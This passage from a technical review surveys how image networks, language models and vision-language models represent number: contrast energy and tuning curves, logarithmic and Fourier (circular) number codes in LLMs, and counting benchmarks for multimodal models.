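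Paul and colleagues compared this account with 16 published response curves that rise with number, from Stoianov and Zorzi's network and Kim and colleagues' untrained network. Contrast energy fitted the curves better than the logarithm of number did. A simple quadratic curve fitted equally well, so the result is only modest evidence about what drives the units. They didn't make this comparison for tuned units.

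In the brains of five people, contrast energy explained responses in early visual cortex slightly better than number did, by about 0.5 percentage points of the variation. In the tuned areas further along, number was the better predictor by about 1 percentage point. Both differences were small but consistent. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* reports that the early response rises less steeply after people adapt to a larger number, so part of the disputed adaptation effect may begin with a contrast signal.

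People don't simply judge contrast energy, though. In the joined-dots illusion, the lines between dots increase the energy, but people see fewer dots. When Paul and colleagues rotated the parts so that they no longer connected, the energy stayed the same, although people see more items in such displays. Paul and colleagues think of contrast energy as an intermediate step from which the brain could work out number. This is plausible for the brain, but it leaves open whether an image network ever works out number from contrast energy.

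### Objects in realistic scenes

In a realistic scene, textures and backgrounds also contribute contrast, so contrast energy is no longer a good guide to the number of objects. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, used computer-generated, photorealistic scenes to test whether number could be read from a network's activity when both the objects and the background changed. Number could be read from networks trained to recognise objects, but untrained networks failed to distinguish the numbers and seemed to encode simple visual statistics of the scene instead.

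This is the best evidence that contrast or something like it explains the responses to number in untrained networks but not in trained ones. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* also reports a difference between a trained AlexNet and an untrained network, finding that a code for number across groups of units appears only after training on pictures. Brandes and colleagues report that decoding number in realistic images from the units that Chapalain and colleagues selected with dots was no better than chance, and that leaving those units out improved the decoding.

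Brandes and colleagues' object-trained network did poorly on their number task. They suggest that the task was harder than Chapalain and colleagues' because it used 16 closely spaced numbers rather than six widely spaced ones. Learning to recognise objects may therefore produce a code for number that is stable across changes of scene but fairly coarse.

Training also makes a difference with dots, but ordinary tests barely show it. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, found number-selective units in both an untrained AlexNet (7.7 percent) and a trained one (5.7 percent). The two networks also supported comparisons between two sets of dots about equally well, with accuracies of 84.5 and 85.4 percent. Cho and colleagues then used black and white dots and asked which image had the higher proportion of white ones. In the hard cases, that image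 had fewer white dots, as when 3 of 4 dots are white in one image and 5 of 10 in the other. A readout of the untrained network was right 49.9 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while a readout of the trained one was right 60.6 percent of the time.

The difference was in how the networks represented the two quantities. If number and proportion vary along similar directions in a network's activity, a readout for one will also respond to the other. In all 12 kinds of network that Cho and colleagues tested, training increased the angle between these directions. They then changed the angle artificially, by up to 15 degrees, without changing the images or the weights. With a larger angle, deleting the directions for one quantity impaired the readout of the other less, although ordinary decoding accuracy hardly changed. So two networks can be equally easy to decode but differ in how independently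 they represent number. However, the readouts were the researchers' own decoders, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks themselves use this independence.

Neither category labels nor photographs were necessary for this change. Training without labels also separated number from proportion, and did so more with computer-generated geometric patterns than with photographs. Training on photographs with shuffled labels left the two less separated than in an untrained network. The change seems to require structured images and a training task that rewards finding the structure.

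Single units can respond to more than one of these quantities. *Multiple Numerical Representations Within Single Units of Deep Neural Networks* (Cho, 2026), a conference abstract by the same first author, reports that in an untrained AlexNet, 2.8 percent of the number-selective units also responded to the proportion of white dots and 1.1 percent to the difference between white and black dots. Both figures are about twice what chance would give.

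In the monkey and human recordings, the overlap between cells tuned to two kinds of input was also two to three times chance. If random wiring can produce an overlap of this size, the size alone is weak evidence that a brain has a special shared code. But the cases differ because number and proportion come from the same dots, while sounds and dots reach the brain by different routes, so the cells tuned to them are less likely to overlap by accident.

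### Training networks to count

Training a network to count doesn't guarantee that it learns an abstract code for number. Zhang and Wu trained a network with the same design as Nasr and colleagues' on 9,600 dot images labelled with their number. It correctly labelled 95.6 percent of new images of the same kind, but when dot size varied 50 percent more than in training, accuracy fell to 64.2 percent. Accuracy stayed high for one to four dots and dropped for larger numbers.

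Training a network to count can change what it represents most strongly. *Counting Training Creates Number-Biased Representations in Deep Neural Networks* compares how easily a linear decoder can read number and total area from a network. Area was easier to read than number in untrained networks and in networks trained on photographs. After training on counting dots, number was much easier to read than area, and this reversal took only one pass through the training images. Number then accounted for 95 percent of the variation along the network's main axis, and area accounted for none.

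The study proposes that learning to count could explain why young children give more weight to area and adults to number. Some reversal was likely, since the training labels rewarded sensitivity to number but not to area. The speed of the reversal and its absence after ordinary image training are more informative. These results don't contradict those of Chapalain and colleagues, because a network's representation of number can generalize across scenes even if the network represents area more strongly.

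Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, trained networks to count one to five copies of a letter, using B, C, D and E, then tested them on F, G, H and J at new levels of brightness. Their dual-stream network receives a series of glimpses, like a person moving their eyes, rather than the whole image at once, as a standard convolutional network does. It gets the position of each glimpse separately from its contents. A recurrent module, which carries information from one glimpse to the next, combines positions and contents into a map of where the items are, and the final layer computes the number from this map.

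The table shows accuracy with the new letters and brightness. In the second test, the image could also contain up to two As, which the network had to ignore. Guessing would give 20 percent accuracy.

| Network | Counting | Counting while ignoring As |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.0% | 25.5% |
| Dual-stream | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Dual-stream without positions | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| Dual-stream without contents | 80.4% | 42.1% |

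Position matters because three glimpses of an F could show three letters or the same letter three times. Keeping position separate from contents lets the network count shapes it has never seen, which is a step towards number as an abstraction. But its training helped by including the correct location of every item. Its reliance on position might also limit it to sets spread out in space. It would probably count three flashes in the same place as one item, so it may not represent number independently of how the items are presented.

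### Teaching a network what numerals mean

A network can also learn that a numeral stands for a quantity. In *Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment*, Strock, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to choose which of two images, each with one to nine dots, had more dots. They then trained it to relate dots to handwritten numerals in one of two ways. In the first, the network compared a set of dots with a numeral and chose the larger number. In the second, it learned to give matching dots and numerals the same label, for example seven dots and the numeral 7, while its training on comparing dots continued. Finally, they tested it on pairs of numerals, which it had never compared.

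The network trained to compare dots with numerals was right 82 percent of the time. The one trained on shared labels was right only 59 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, although it labelled images correctly 88 percent of the time. Strock and colleagues also measured where the average response to each number fell along one axis of each network's activity. In the network trained on comparison, the positions of dots and numerals correlated at 0.94, and the average gap between them was 12 percent of the distance between the positions for one dot and nine dots. In the network trained on labels, the correlation was 0.47 and the gap was 23 percent.

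The gap is more informative than the correlation because it tests whether the two formats share coordinates and not just an order. The labelling result is also a warning that a system can give the same answer for seven dots and for "7" without representing them the same way.

The comparison route may have succeeded for a less interesting reason. The two numbers in each pair always differed and the pairs were random, so the numeral 9 was always the larger one, 5 was larger half of the time and 1 never was. A network could learn how often each numeral is larger and use this to compare two numerals. Dots acquire the same association, so the shared axis might represent "likely to be the larger one" more than quantity. The study of integers and fractions in the human brain had the same problem. Here, a test with a different task, such as adding a numeral to a set of dots, would help distinguish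 the two explanations.

When the network was then trained only on comparing numerals, the average gap between the formats grew from 12 to 28 percent, and its accuracy with dots fell from above 94 percent to around 75. The order of the numbers stayed nearly the same in both formats. The wider gap resembles the separation of dots and digits that may occur as children grow older, but the network may just have forgotten a task it was no longer trained on.

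### What a matching tuning curve shows

Part of the close resemblance between the units' tuning curves and those of monkey neurons comes from the analysis. Nasr and colleagues chose each unit's preferred number as the one with the highest response, averaged units with the same preferred number, and rescaled the average from 0 to 1. Even random responses would produce a peak this way. The highest of 16 random values from a normal distribution is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Because that value always falls at the "preferred" number, averaging keeps the peak and flattens everything else. A fairer method would choose the preferred number with half of the images and draw the curve with the other half.

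Random responses would not produce the gradual slopes on either side of the peak, but any unit whose response changes smoothly with the image will have them. Contrast energy can make these slopes look logarithmic, because going from 2 to 4 dots adds almost three times as much contrast energy as going from 20 to 22.

The animal studies used the same kind of selection test, and Nasr and colleagues matched their number of images to the monkey experiments. With many more trials, many of the animals' number neurons might also show slight responses to area or shape and fail the test. The animal could still use these neurons, just as number can still be read from networks in which almost no units pass.

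A matching curve therefore shows that ordinary visual processing is enough to produce such tuning. This supports Nasr and colleagues' proposal that the number sense could arise from general visual mechanisms, without a special system for number. The match is much weaker evidence that brains and networks converge on the same abstraction, because untrained networks have similar curves but could not determine the number of objects in Chapalain and colleagues' scenes.

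The comparison also covers only a small part of what the monkey cells do. Some prefrontal cells respond to the number of sounds as well as dots, and keep responding after the dots have gone. Nasr and colleagues' network has no sound input and no memory from one image to the next. The numerals in Strock and colleagues' experiment were also pictures, so they tested a change of format within vision. Researchers can test for a code shared across modalities only in models that take more than one kind of input, such as those that combine an image network with a language model.

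## How language models encode numbers, and why different models agree

A language model trained only on text learns about numbers entirely from how people write numerals and number words, without images of three dots or recordings of three beeps. Researchers have found two main structures in what such models learn. One is a compressed scale, on which large numbers lie closer together than small ones, much as they seem to in people and monkeys. The other repeats at regular intervals, so it groups numbers by properties such as their last digit. Models from different developers share both structures. This may be because they have learned the same concept of number, or only because they were trained on similar text.

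### The compressed scale

Language models show the distance effect. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), a model judged which of two three-digit numerals was larger. With 8,192 examples to learn from, it was right 97 percent of the time when one number was half the other, but 68 percent when they differed by a fifteenth. This alone is weak evidence for an inner scale, as it is when people judge symbols.

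To measure how language models space numbers internally, Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into sentences such as "The number 20 is a quantity", recorded the residual stream at the number, and averaged the results over five sentences. In Llama-3-8B, at the layers with the best fit, the distances between these averaged representations, across all 325 pairs of numbers, correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with the numbers' distances on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 on a linear scale. The logarithmic scale also fitted better at every layer tested in the second half of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, though less closely in Qwen.

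Larger numbers have more digits, so the scale might only reflect the number of digits. Cacioli measured the effect of each factor while controlling for the other. Log-magnitude explained 55 to 63 percent of the variance in the distances, and the number of digits explained 8 to 15 percent.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether language models encode numbers on a logarithmic or a linear scale. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) found that the answer depends on the method. They scored the spacing of numbers in six models so that 1 meant logarithmic and 10 meant linear. The scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.33 along the direction in which the models' activity varied most, and from 1.15 to about 15 along the direction that best predicted the number. The second method resembles the linear probes that Zhu and colleagues used when they concluded that the code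 was linear.

Cacioli argues that a linear probe can recover numbers quite well from a smooth logarithmic curve because the curve is nearly straight over short ranges. The numbers from 500 to 1,000, for example, correlate with their logarithms at above 0.99. The fit can look good even over a long range, since the correlation for the numbers from 1 to 1,000 is about 0.87. A successful linear probe therefore shows that the number can be recovered, but not that the model spaces numbers evenly.

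AlQuabeh and colleagues also give reasons for caution. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main direction of variation ordered the numbers only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.41. In Pythia and Mistral, random strings of letters, which differ in length but not in quantity, had rank correlations of 0.89, almost as high as those for numbers. Part of what looks like a number line in these models may therefore reflect the length of the string.

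A model can have the scale without being able to use it. Mistral had the same logarithmic geometry as Llama, but in Cacioli's tests it identified the larger of two numerals only 50 percent of the time, while Llama did so 99.9 percent of the time. Cacioli also pushed Llama's internal state along the magnitude direction. At layer 5, this changed its comparisons about four times as much as a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the geometry was clearest, it changed them only 1.2 times as much. The later layers might still use magnitude in a way that a push along one straight line doesn't affect.

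### Numbers on circles

The repeating structure consists of Fourier features, which place each number on a circle. For a period T, the position of the number n is

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

With T = 10, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 2 is at 72 degrees, which gives the point (0.31, 0.95). The number 12 is one full turn further on, and 52 is five full turns further on, so all three occupy the same point. A magnitude code, whether linear or logarithmic, cannot do this because it has to place 52 further from 2 than it places 12.

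With T = 2, all even numbers share one position and all odd numbers share another. With T = 5, the numbers 2 and 7 have the same position. The two positions together determine a number's last digit. For example, 2 is the only digit that is even and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found strong components with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL and similar patterns in other models. They then fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, reaching 99.7 percent accuracy, and filtered different components out of its layers. To get exact answers, the model needed both the slow components, which have long periods and carry approximate magnitude, and the fast ones. Without the slow components, accuracy fell to 6 percent, and wrong answers were typically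 off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. Without the fast components, accuracy fell to 27 percent, and wrong answers were typically off by less than 6.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) combines the linear and circular structures in one formula. It describes each number n from 0 to 99 by nine values: n itself and two coordinates for its position on each of four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix.

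Circles make addition easy, because adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the circle with T = 10, 15 is at 180 degrees, the position of 5, and 93 is at 108 degrees, the position of 3. The angles add up to 288 degrees, the position of 8, which is the last digit of 108. The larger circle and the line supply the rest of the answer.

To check whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum, replaced its internal state for the first number with the helix description of a different number, and measured how far its output shifted towards the new answer. The shift was 86 percent of the shift from replacing the complete state. The circles without the line produced 82 percent, so they account for most of the effect. For multiplying by 1.5 and some other tasks, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size, which suggests the model has structure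 that the helix leaves out.

A model can also have the right features without combining them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that at the position where Llama-3.2-1B was about to give the answer to a sum, a probe could read the last digits of the two inputs with 87 and 98 percent accuracy. Its accuracy for the last digit of their sum was only 12.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Extra training on numerical properties raised this to 84.8 percent. Fourier directions also seem to have only a weak effect on the answers in the multimodal model Gemma.

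The circles are compatible with the logarithmic scale, but Cacioli's test could hardly detect a code for the last digit. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards in that test, 16 were multiples of 10, so those 16 shared one position on the circle with T = 10. The test could still measure how a model spaces numbers such as 20, 200 and 700.

### Numbers as strings of digits

How a number is written also affects how models represent it. In Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues' *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), six models rated how similar every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 was. The researchers compared the ratings with a distance based on logarithms and with edit distance, which is the number of characters one must change, add or delete to turn one string into another. The edit distance between 100 and 200 is only 1, even though 200 is twice 100.

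On average, logarithmic distance alone explained about 61 percent of the variance in the ratings, and adding edit distance raised this to 73 percent. Telling the models to treat the numbers as integers reduced the influence of spelling but didn't remove it. In Llama-3.1-70B, edit distance explained slightly more of the variance than logarithmic distance did when the numbers were in base 4, which is rare in ordinary text.

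This can lead to mistakes. Marjieh and colleagues asked models to choose between test tubes with concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million when the target was 785. The second is far closer, but the first shares two digits with the target. On problems of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37 percent of the time with three-digit numbers and 47 percent with five-digit ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.02 and 0.41 percent, so shared digits had almost no effect on some models' choices. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that recent embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search, still followed shared digits more closely than numerical distance.

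Cacioli's control for the number of digits doesn't settle this, because 685, 785 and 791 all have three digits. The circle with T = 10 raises the same issue, since numbers share a position on it exactly when they end in the same character. But Llama 3 can't get this circle directly from the characters, because it receives each number up to 999 as a single token, and nothing in the token for 52 indicates that the number ends in 2. The model has to learn this from how people use 52 and other numbers in text.

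### From numerals to number words

If these codes represent numbers rather than digit strings, they should also apply to number words. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to read each digit of a numeral from its position on a circle, then tested the probes on the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. At the best layer, the probes were right 68.6 percent of the time, far above chance, though picking the best layer inflates the figure somewhat. This cross-decoding between two formats suggests that the model partly translates "twenty-two" into the code for 22.

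Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined single units in 17 models and found some in every model that were strongly tuned to number. When they selected units by how well a straight line fitted their responses, they found only units whose responses rose or fell as the number increased. When they also allowed curved responses, they found units in every model that responded most strongly to a number in the middle of the range, though these were rare among the best-tuned units in the Qwen models. Results from animal recordings depend on a similar choice of how to select cells.

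Wu, Zhao and Chen compared how units that preferred a middle number in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models responded to numerals such as "17" and to words such as "seventeen". The tuning curves for the two notations had correlations of 0.59 to 0.70. Randomly chosen units had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so only the difference is evidence of a shared code. That difference was large in Phi but modest in one of the Mistral models. The overlap is greater than the recordings from the human medial temporal lobe showed between numerals and dots, but numerals and number words are both symbols and appear in similar sentences.

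### Agreement across model families

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the input embeddings of numbers between every pair of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. In every pair, numbers scored higher than a baseline of 1,000 random tokens that all the models had in common, although some models, especially in the Phi family, matched the others less well.

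Štefánik and colleagues also ranked the Fourier components of each model's number embeddings by strength. All eight models had the same 63 components at the top. The perfect agreement is less striking because the researchers chose 63 as the largest number that produced it, but two unrelated rankings would be expected to share fewer than ten of their top 63 by chance.

Within each model, a probe designed to look for waves could read numbers in everyday sentences with more than 80 percent accuracy at most layers. Probes trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except the first and last. When a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, Štefánik and colleagues pushed its internal state towards the wave pattern for the right answer. In the best cases, this corrected 30 percent of the errors in multiplication and 42 percent in division. The corrections show that later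 layers can use a number in this form. Because the researchers supplied the right answer, they don't show that the models would have found it themselves if their wave patterns had been cleaner.

Comparing models with RSA can establish only that they share a geometry. Ranking the components shows only which periods are strong in each model, not how the individual numbers are arranged.

### Strong periods without usable structure

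In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much can be inferred from strong periods. They computed the strength of every period in the number embeddings of many systems, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with quite different designs, and older methods that give each word one fixed vector. All of the systems had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, which the researchers call Fourier spikes.

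The spikes appeared even without a model. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurred in the training text and treated that count as the number's embedding. The counts rise and fall with a period of 10 because some last digits are more common than others. For example, people like round numbers, so they probably write 50 more often than 49 or 51.

To find out whether the spikes correspond to something usable, Fu and colleagues trained several networks of roughly similar size on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained linear probes to read n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from the embeddings. For T = 10, this is the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa:

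κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A score of 0 percent means guessing and 100 percent means perfect. The transformer scored 85 percent for T = 10, which means it got about 87 percent of the last digits right. Gated DeltaNet, a modern network that processes text in sequence, scored 78 percent. An LSTM, an older type of sequential network, scored about 0 percent, although its spikes were larger than the transformer's. The LSTM was trained with a different algorithm, but the transformer still scored 72 percent when trained with that algorithm.

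### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike can be as large as one likes while a linear probe does almost no better than guessing. Their proof uses a simple example. Any number can be written as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the full periods. With T = 10, the number 52 has r = 2 and m = 5. Suppose that the embedding of n is just one number:

e(n) = Ar + Bm

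A controls how far apart the last digits are, and B controls how far the embedding moves with each additional ten. The table uses A = 5 with a small and a large value of B.

| n | r | m | e(n) if B = 0.03 | e(n) if B = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 10.00 | 10 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 10.03 | 41 |
| 52 | 2 | 5 | 10.15 | 165 |
| 53 | 3 | 5 | 15.15 | 170 |
| 992 | 2 | 99 | 12.97 | 3,079 |

When B is 0.03, every number ending in 2 lies between positions 10 and 13 on the line, and every number ending in 3 lies between positions 15 and 18. Nine cuts along the line separate the ten last digits perfectly. When B is 31, neighbouring tens overlap. The number 12, for example, lies between the numbers 8 and 9. Any long stretch of the line contains all ten last digits about equally often. A linear probe can only divide the line into ten stretches and give each one label, so it gets at most 109 of the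 1,000 numbers right.

The period-10 components are equally strong in both cases because their strength depends only on the average embedding for each last digit. Each last digit occurs once in every block of ten numbers, so B adds the same amount to all ten averages and leaves the differences between them unchanged. If B were 50, e(n) would be exactly 5n, an ordinary number line. The period-10 components would be just as strong, but they would not stand out as a spike because the neighbouring periods would be about equally strong.

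The theorem also rules out a successful linear probe when the period-T components are zero. This holds for logistic regression, the kind of probe Fu and colleagues trained, but not for every linear rule, because a well-placed cut can sometimes beat guessing even when the group averages are equal. The practical conclusion is still that a spike shows the averages differ, but a probe also needs the numbers in each group to stay close to their average in some direction.

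Real embeddings have many dimensions, but even in the direction that best separated the LSTM's last digits, the ratio of the differences between groups to the spread within them was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. Fu and colleagues then gave the LSTM residual connections, which let each layer add to a running vector as in a transformer. Its score rose from chance to 39 for T = 10, and to 85 for T = 2. So the text contained the necessary information, but the original LSTM didn't organize it in a way that a linear probe could use.

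### Which features of the text matter

Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer fixed and removed different kinds of information from its training. In some versions, they limited how many tokens or numbers the model could use together. In others, they replaced the numbers in the text.

| What the model learned from | Score for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
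| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Stretches of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Stretches of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Stretches of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a series of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping only overall frequencies | about 0 |

The spikes remained after all of these changes, including the last. How often each number appears is therefore enough to produce spikes, but not a code from which a probe can read the last digit.

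That code depends on several sources of information. A model that never saw two numbers together still scored 45, so it learned something from the words around each number. A model whose numbers came from unrelated documents scored 28.8, so it learned something from the order of the numbers alone. No single source was enough for the full result. The training algorithm also mattered, but the one that worked better for the transformer worked slightly worse for another design, Mamba-2.

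Models with a readable code may also learn arithmetic faster. When Fu and colleagues trained the models further on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, the original model improved much faster than the one trained on random replacements. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the last-digit code, because the second model also couldn't learn anything else about what numbers mean from context.

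### Learning the same structure from addition

Models can also learn this code without training on text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, probes could read n mod 2, 5 and 10 from the learned embeddings almost perfectly, regardless of the training algorithm. The probes scored close to chance when the numbers had at most three digits.

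Harder sums give a tidier code because the model receives long numbers in groups of three digits. This turns 745,612 + 381,905 into two smaller sums. In the last group, 612 + 905 is 1,517, so the model has to write 517 and carry 1. To do this, it must learn the remainder after division by 1,000, which also determines the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When every number is a single token, the model never has to carry, so it can treat the numbers as arbitrary labels and memorize the label that answers each pair.

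To confirm this, Fu and colleagues gave two models the same six-digit sums. One split the numbers into groups of three digits, and the other represented most numbers as single tokens. Only the first learned the code. The researchers also changed the number base. In base 15, the model learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, and in base 16 it learned none.

The paper explains the difference by noting that 10 and 15 are each the product of two different primes, so a model can split the task into two smaller ones, whereas 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2. This explanation seems incomplete. In base 16 as in base 10, whether a sum is even or odd depends only on whether its parts are even or odd, so it's unclear why the model didn't at least learn that. But the experiment does show that the periods depend on the notation as well as the numbers.

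### What agreement between text models is evidence of

Large language models learn from similar web text, almost all of which uses decimal numerals, so their number representations are not independent. Word frequencies alone can produce matching spikes. The finding that eight models share their top 63 components is weak evidence that they share a concept of number, because the components are ranked by strength and a table of word counts has some of the same strong periods.

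Readable last digits in different models are better evidence that the models have learned the same thing, because the networks had to combine information from many contexts and one design failed to do so. Even here, the models seem to share mainly knowledge of decimal notation. A multiple of 10 is a multiple of 10 in any notation, but that fact is particularly useful when numbers are written in base 10.

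Some agreement is harder to attribute to notation. In most of the models that Fu and colleagues tested, including several large ones, probes could not read n mod 7. In DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, they scored 84 for n mod 7 and 92 for n mod 9. A number's last digit gives no information about either remainder. Very large models may therefore learn more general arithmetic, but text could also contain simpler clues, such as people counting days in weeks.

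The compressed scale is closer to what we would call quantity, and how often each number occurs doesn't fully explain it. Cacioli matched the numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency, and the nouns showed no comparable scale. But text contains many other clues to size. For example, people use 3 and 4 in more similar sentences than 3 and 400. Even the simple word model that Anceresi and colleagues studied learned numerical distance from such clues.

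Cacioli found that the frequency of a number n in a large sample of web text fell roughly as n^−0.77. One theory holds that a logarithmic code is efficient for quantities distributed this way, but Cacioli points out that the evidence is correlational. To test whether the distribution causes the compression, researchers would have to train models on text in which large numbers are as common as small ones and see whether the compression disappears.

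Language models may still have a concept of quantity. People's use of numbers reflects the world, where families of three are far more common than families of three hundred, so a model can learn real facts about quantities from text. This fits the modest reading of the Platonic representation hypothesis, in which networks converge on whatever structure generates their observations. For these models, that structure includes decimal notation and people's preference for round numbers as well as quantities in the world.

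Sets of objects offer a way to separate these influences, because they have no digits. Groups of 2, 12 and 52 apples look no more alike than groups of 2, 11 and 53, so a model that learned number only from pictures of sets would have no obvious reason to put 2, 12 and 52 at the same point on a circle. It could still learn a compressed scale, as image networks seem to do without any text.

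## Counting tests and probes of models that take both images and text

A vision-language model accepts both images and text, so it can receive 52 as a photograph of 52 apples or as a typed numeral. Most have three parts. The vision encoder, usually a transformer, cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. The connector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model processes the converted patches together with the typed question and writes an answer.

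Designs differ in how closely they join their vision and language parts. LLaVA-1.5 uses a very small network as its connector, while Qwen3-VL also feeds information from several stages of the vision encoder directly into layers of the language model. CLIP, an older model, has an image encoder and a text encoder with no connector between them, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. It cannot write, so researchers get an answer by checking which of several texts has the vector closest to the image's.

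Information about number can disappear at any of these stages. The patches may be too coarse. One version of CLIP shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 49 patches, so in a picture of 100 apples some patches must contain several. The encoder may represent apples without representing how many there are, and the connector may drop information that the encoder represented. The language model may fail to combine the patches into a total, or it may form the right total but write the wrong numeral. Each failure produces a wrong answer, but only the last is a failure to connect a quantity with its symbol.

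### How well the models count

Early models often miscounted even small sets. Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024), in *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, showed four models pictures of one to ten apples, people, butterflies, dots or clip-art objects. Two smaller models, ViLT and BLIP-2, were right 28.0 and 29.6 percent of the time and made mistakes even with one or two objects. GPT-4V reached 73.9 percent and an early version of Gemini 70.6 percent. Image generators also had trouble producing the number of objects requested. DALL-E 2 sometimes drew the wrong number of dots but arranged them in the shape of the requested digit, because it had connected a request for eight dots, for example, with the look of an 8 rather than with a quantity.

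By October 2026, the best models could count far more objects, but others still failed above six or seven. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models at low reasoning effort on black dots and two sets of photographs. The table shows six of them. A model's exact range is the largest number of dots up to which it counts correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

| Model | Exact range | Up to 60 dots | Photos of 2–10 objects | Photos of 8–80 objects |
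|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100% | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 96% | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 72% | 74% | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 48% | 66% | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 48% | 67% | 12% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 54% | 59% | 14% |

Some newer models probably do better. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon placed first on counting in *Vision Evals*, a ranking run by Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools. The model averaged 89.4 percent over five visual tasks, including counting.

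*HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found that crowded scenes remain difficult. The best model counted up to 20 everyday objects correctly about 93 percent of the time. On images densely packed with symbols, the highest score was 49 percent, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most open models scored below 10 percent. Models can also answer from knowledge learned from text rather than from the image. When a picture contradicted that knowledge, for example by showing a lobster with one claw, the best model was right only 73.6 percent of the time.

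A model also has to decide what counts as one item. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested models on photographs with mirrors and glass, with each model at its strongest reasoning setting. When asked how many times an object appeared, including reflections, Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by an average of 20 percent of the correct number, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 25 percent. Five people who answered the same questions were off by an average of 0.6 percent. When asked how many objects there really were, the models were off by 27 and 38 percent, and the people by 0.8 percent.

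Even a perfect score on a counting test would not show that a model has a common code for number. When Jia and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash for only a number, it typically still wrote about 480 tokens of hidden reasoning first, and more than 3,000 for 150 dots. When they had it reason openly about 80 or more dots, six of its 30 replies tallied the dots row by row, and all six were exactly right. The other 24 estimated the number in each region and added the estimates, and only eight were right. A model that lists items and then counts the list has turned a visual task into a text task. It needs to recognise each item, but it doesn't need an internal state that represents the quantity in the image. A low score is equally hard to interpret, because a model might represent the quantity well and fail to name it.

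### NumerosityVLM

In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of seven open models to find out where the models lose information about number. They created 10,800 artificial images of apples, butterflies or human figures, in 12 different numbers from 1 to 100. Six conditions vary the objects' size, arrangement and appearance, with 50 images for each combination of object, number and condition.

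| Condition | What the images look like | Four stronger models | Three weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | objects 50 pixels wide, placed at random | 78% | 20% |
| Fixed total area | objects get smaller as the number rises | 79% | 32% |
| Fixed extent | objects get more crowded as the number rises | 78% | 21% |
| No texture | plain coloured silhouettes | 72% | 18% |
| No shape | coloured dots | 78% | 17% |
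| No colour | grey dots | 81% | 18% |

The models chose from a list of the 12 numbers, so guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time. Above five, each number on the list is roughly 1.45 times the one before, so an estimate within about 20 percent is usually close enough to pick the right one. The stronger models were right 95 percent of the time for one to four objects, 86 percent for 5 to 20, and 52 percent above that. All seven models tended to underestimate numbers above 50.

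The stronger models did about as well with grey dots as with pictures of apples, so their answers don't depend much on the kind of item. The weaker models improved most when total area stayed fixed. That may be because the objects are larger in this condition, where a single apple is 500 pixels wide instead of 50. Object size also indicates the number, since each object is smaller when there are more of them.

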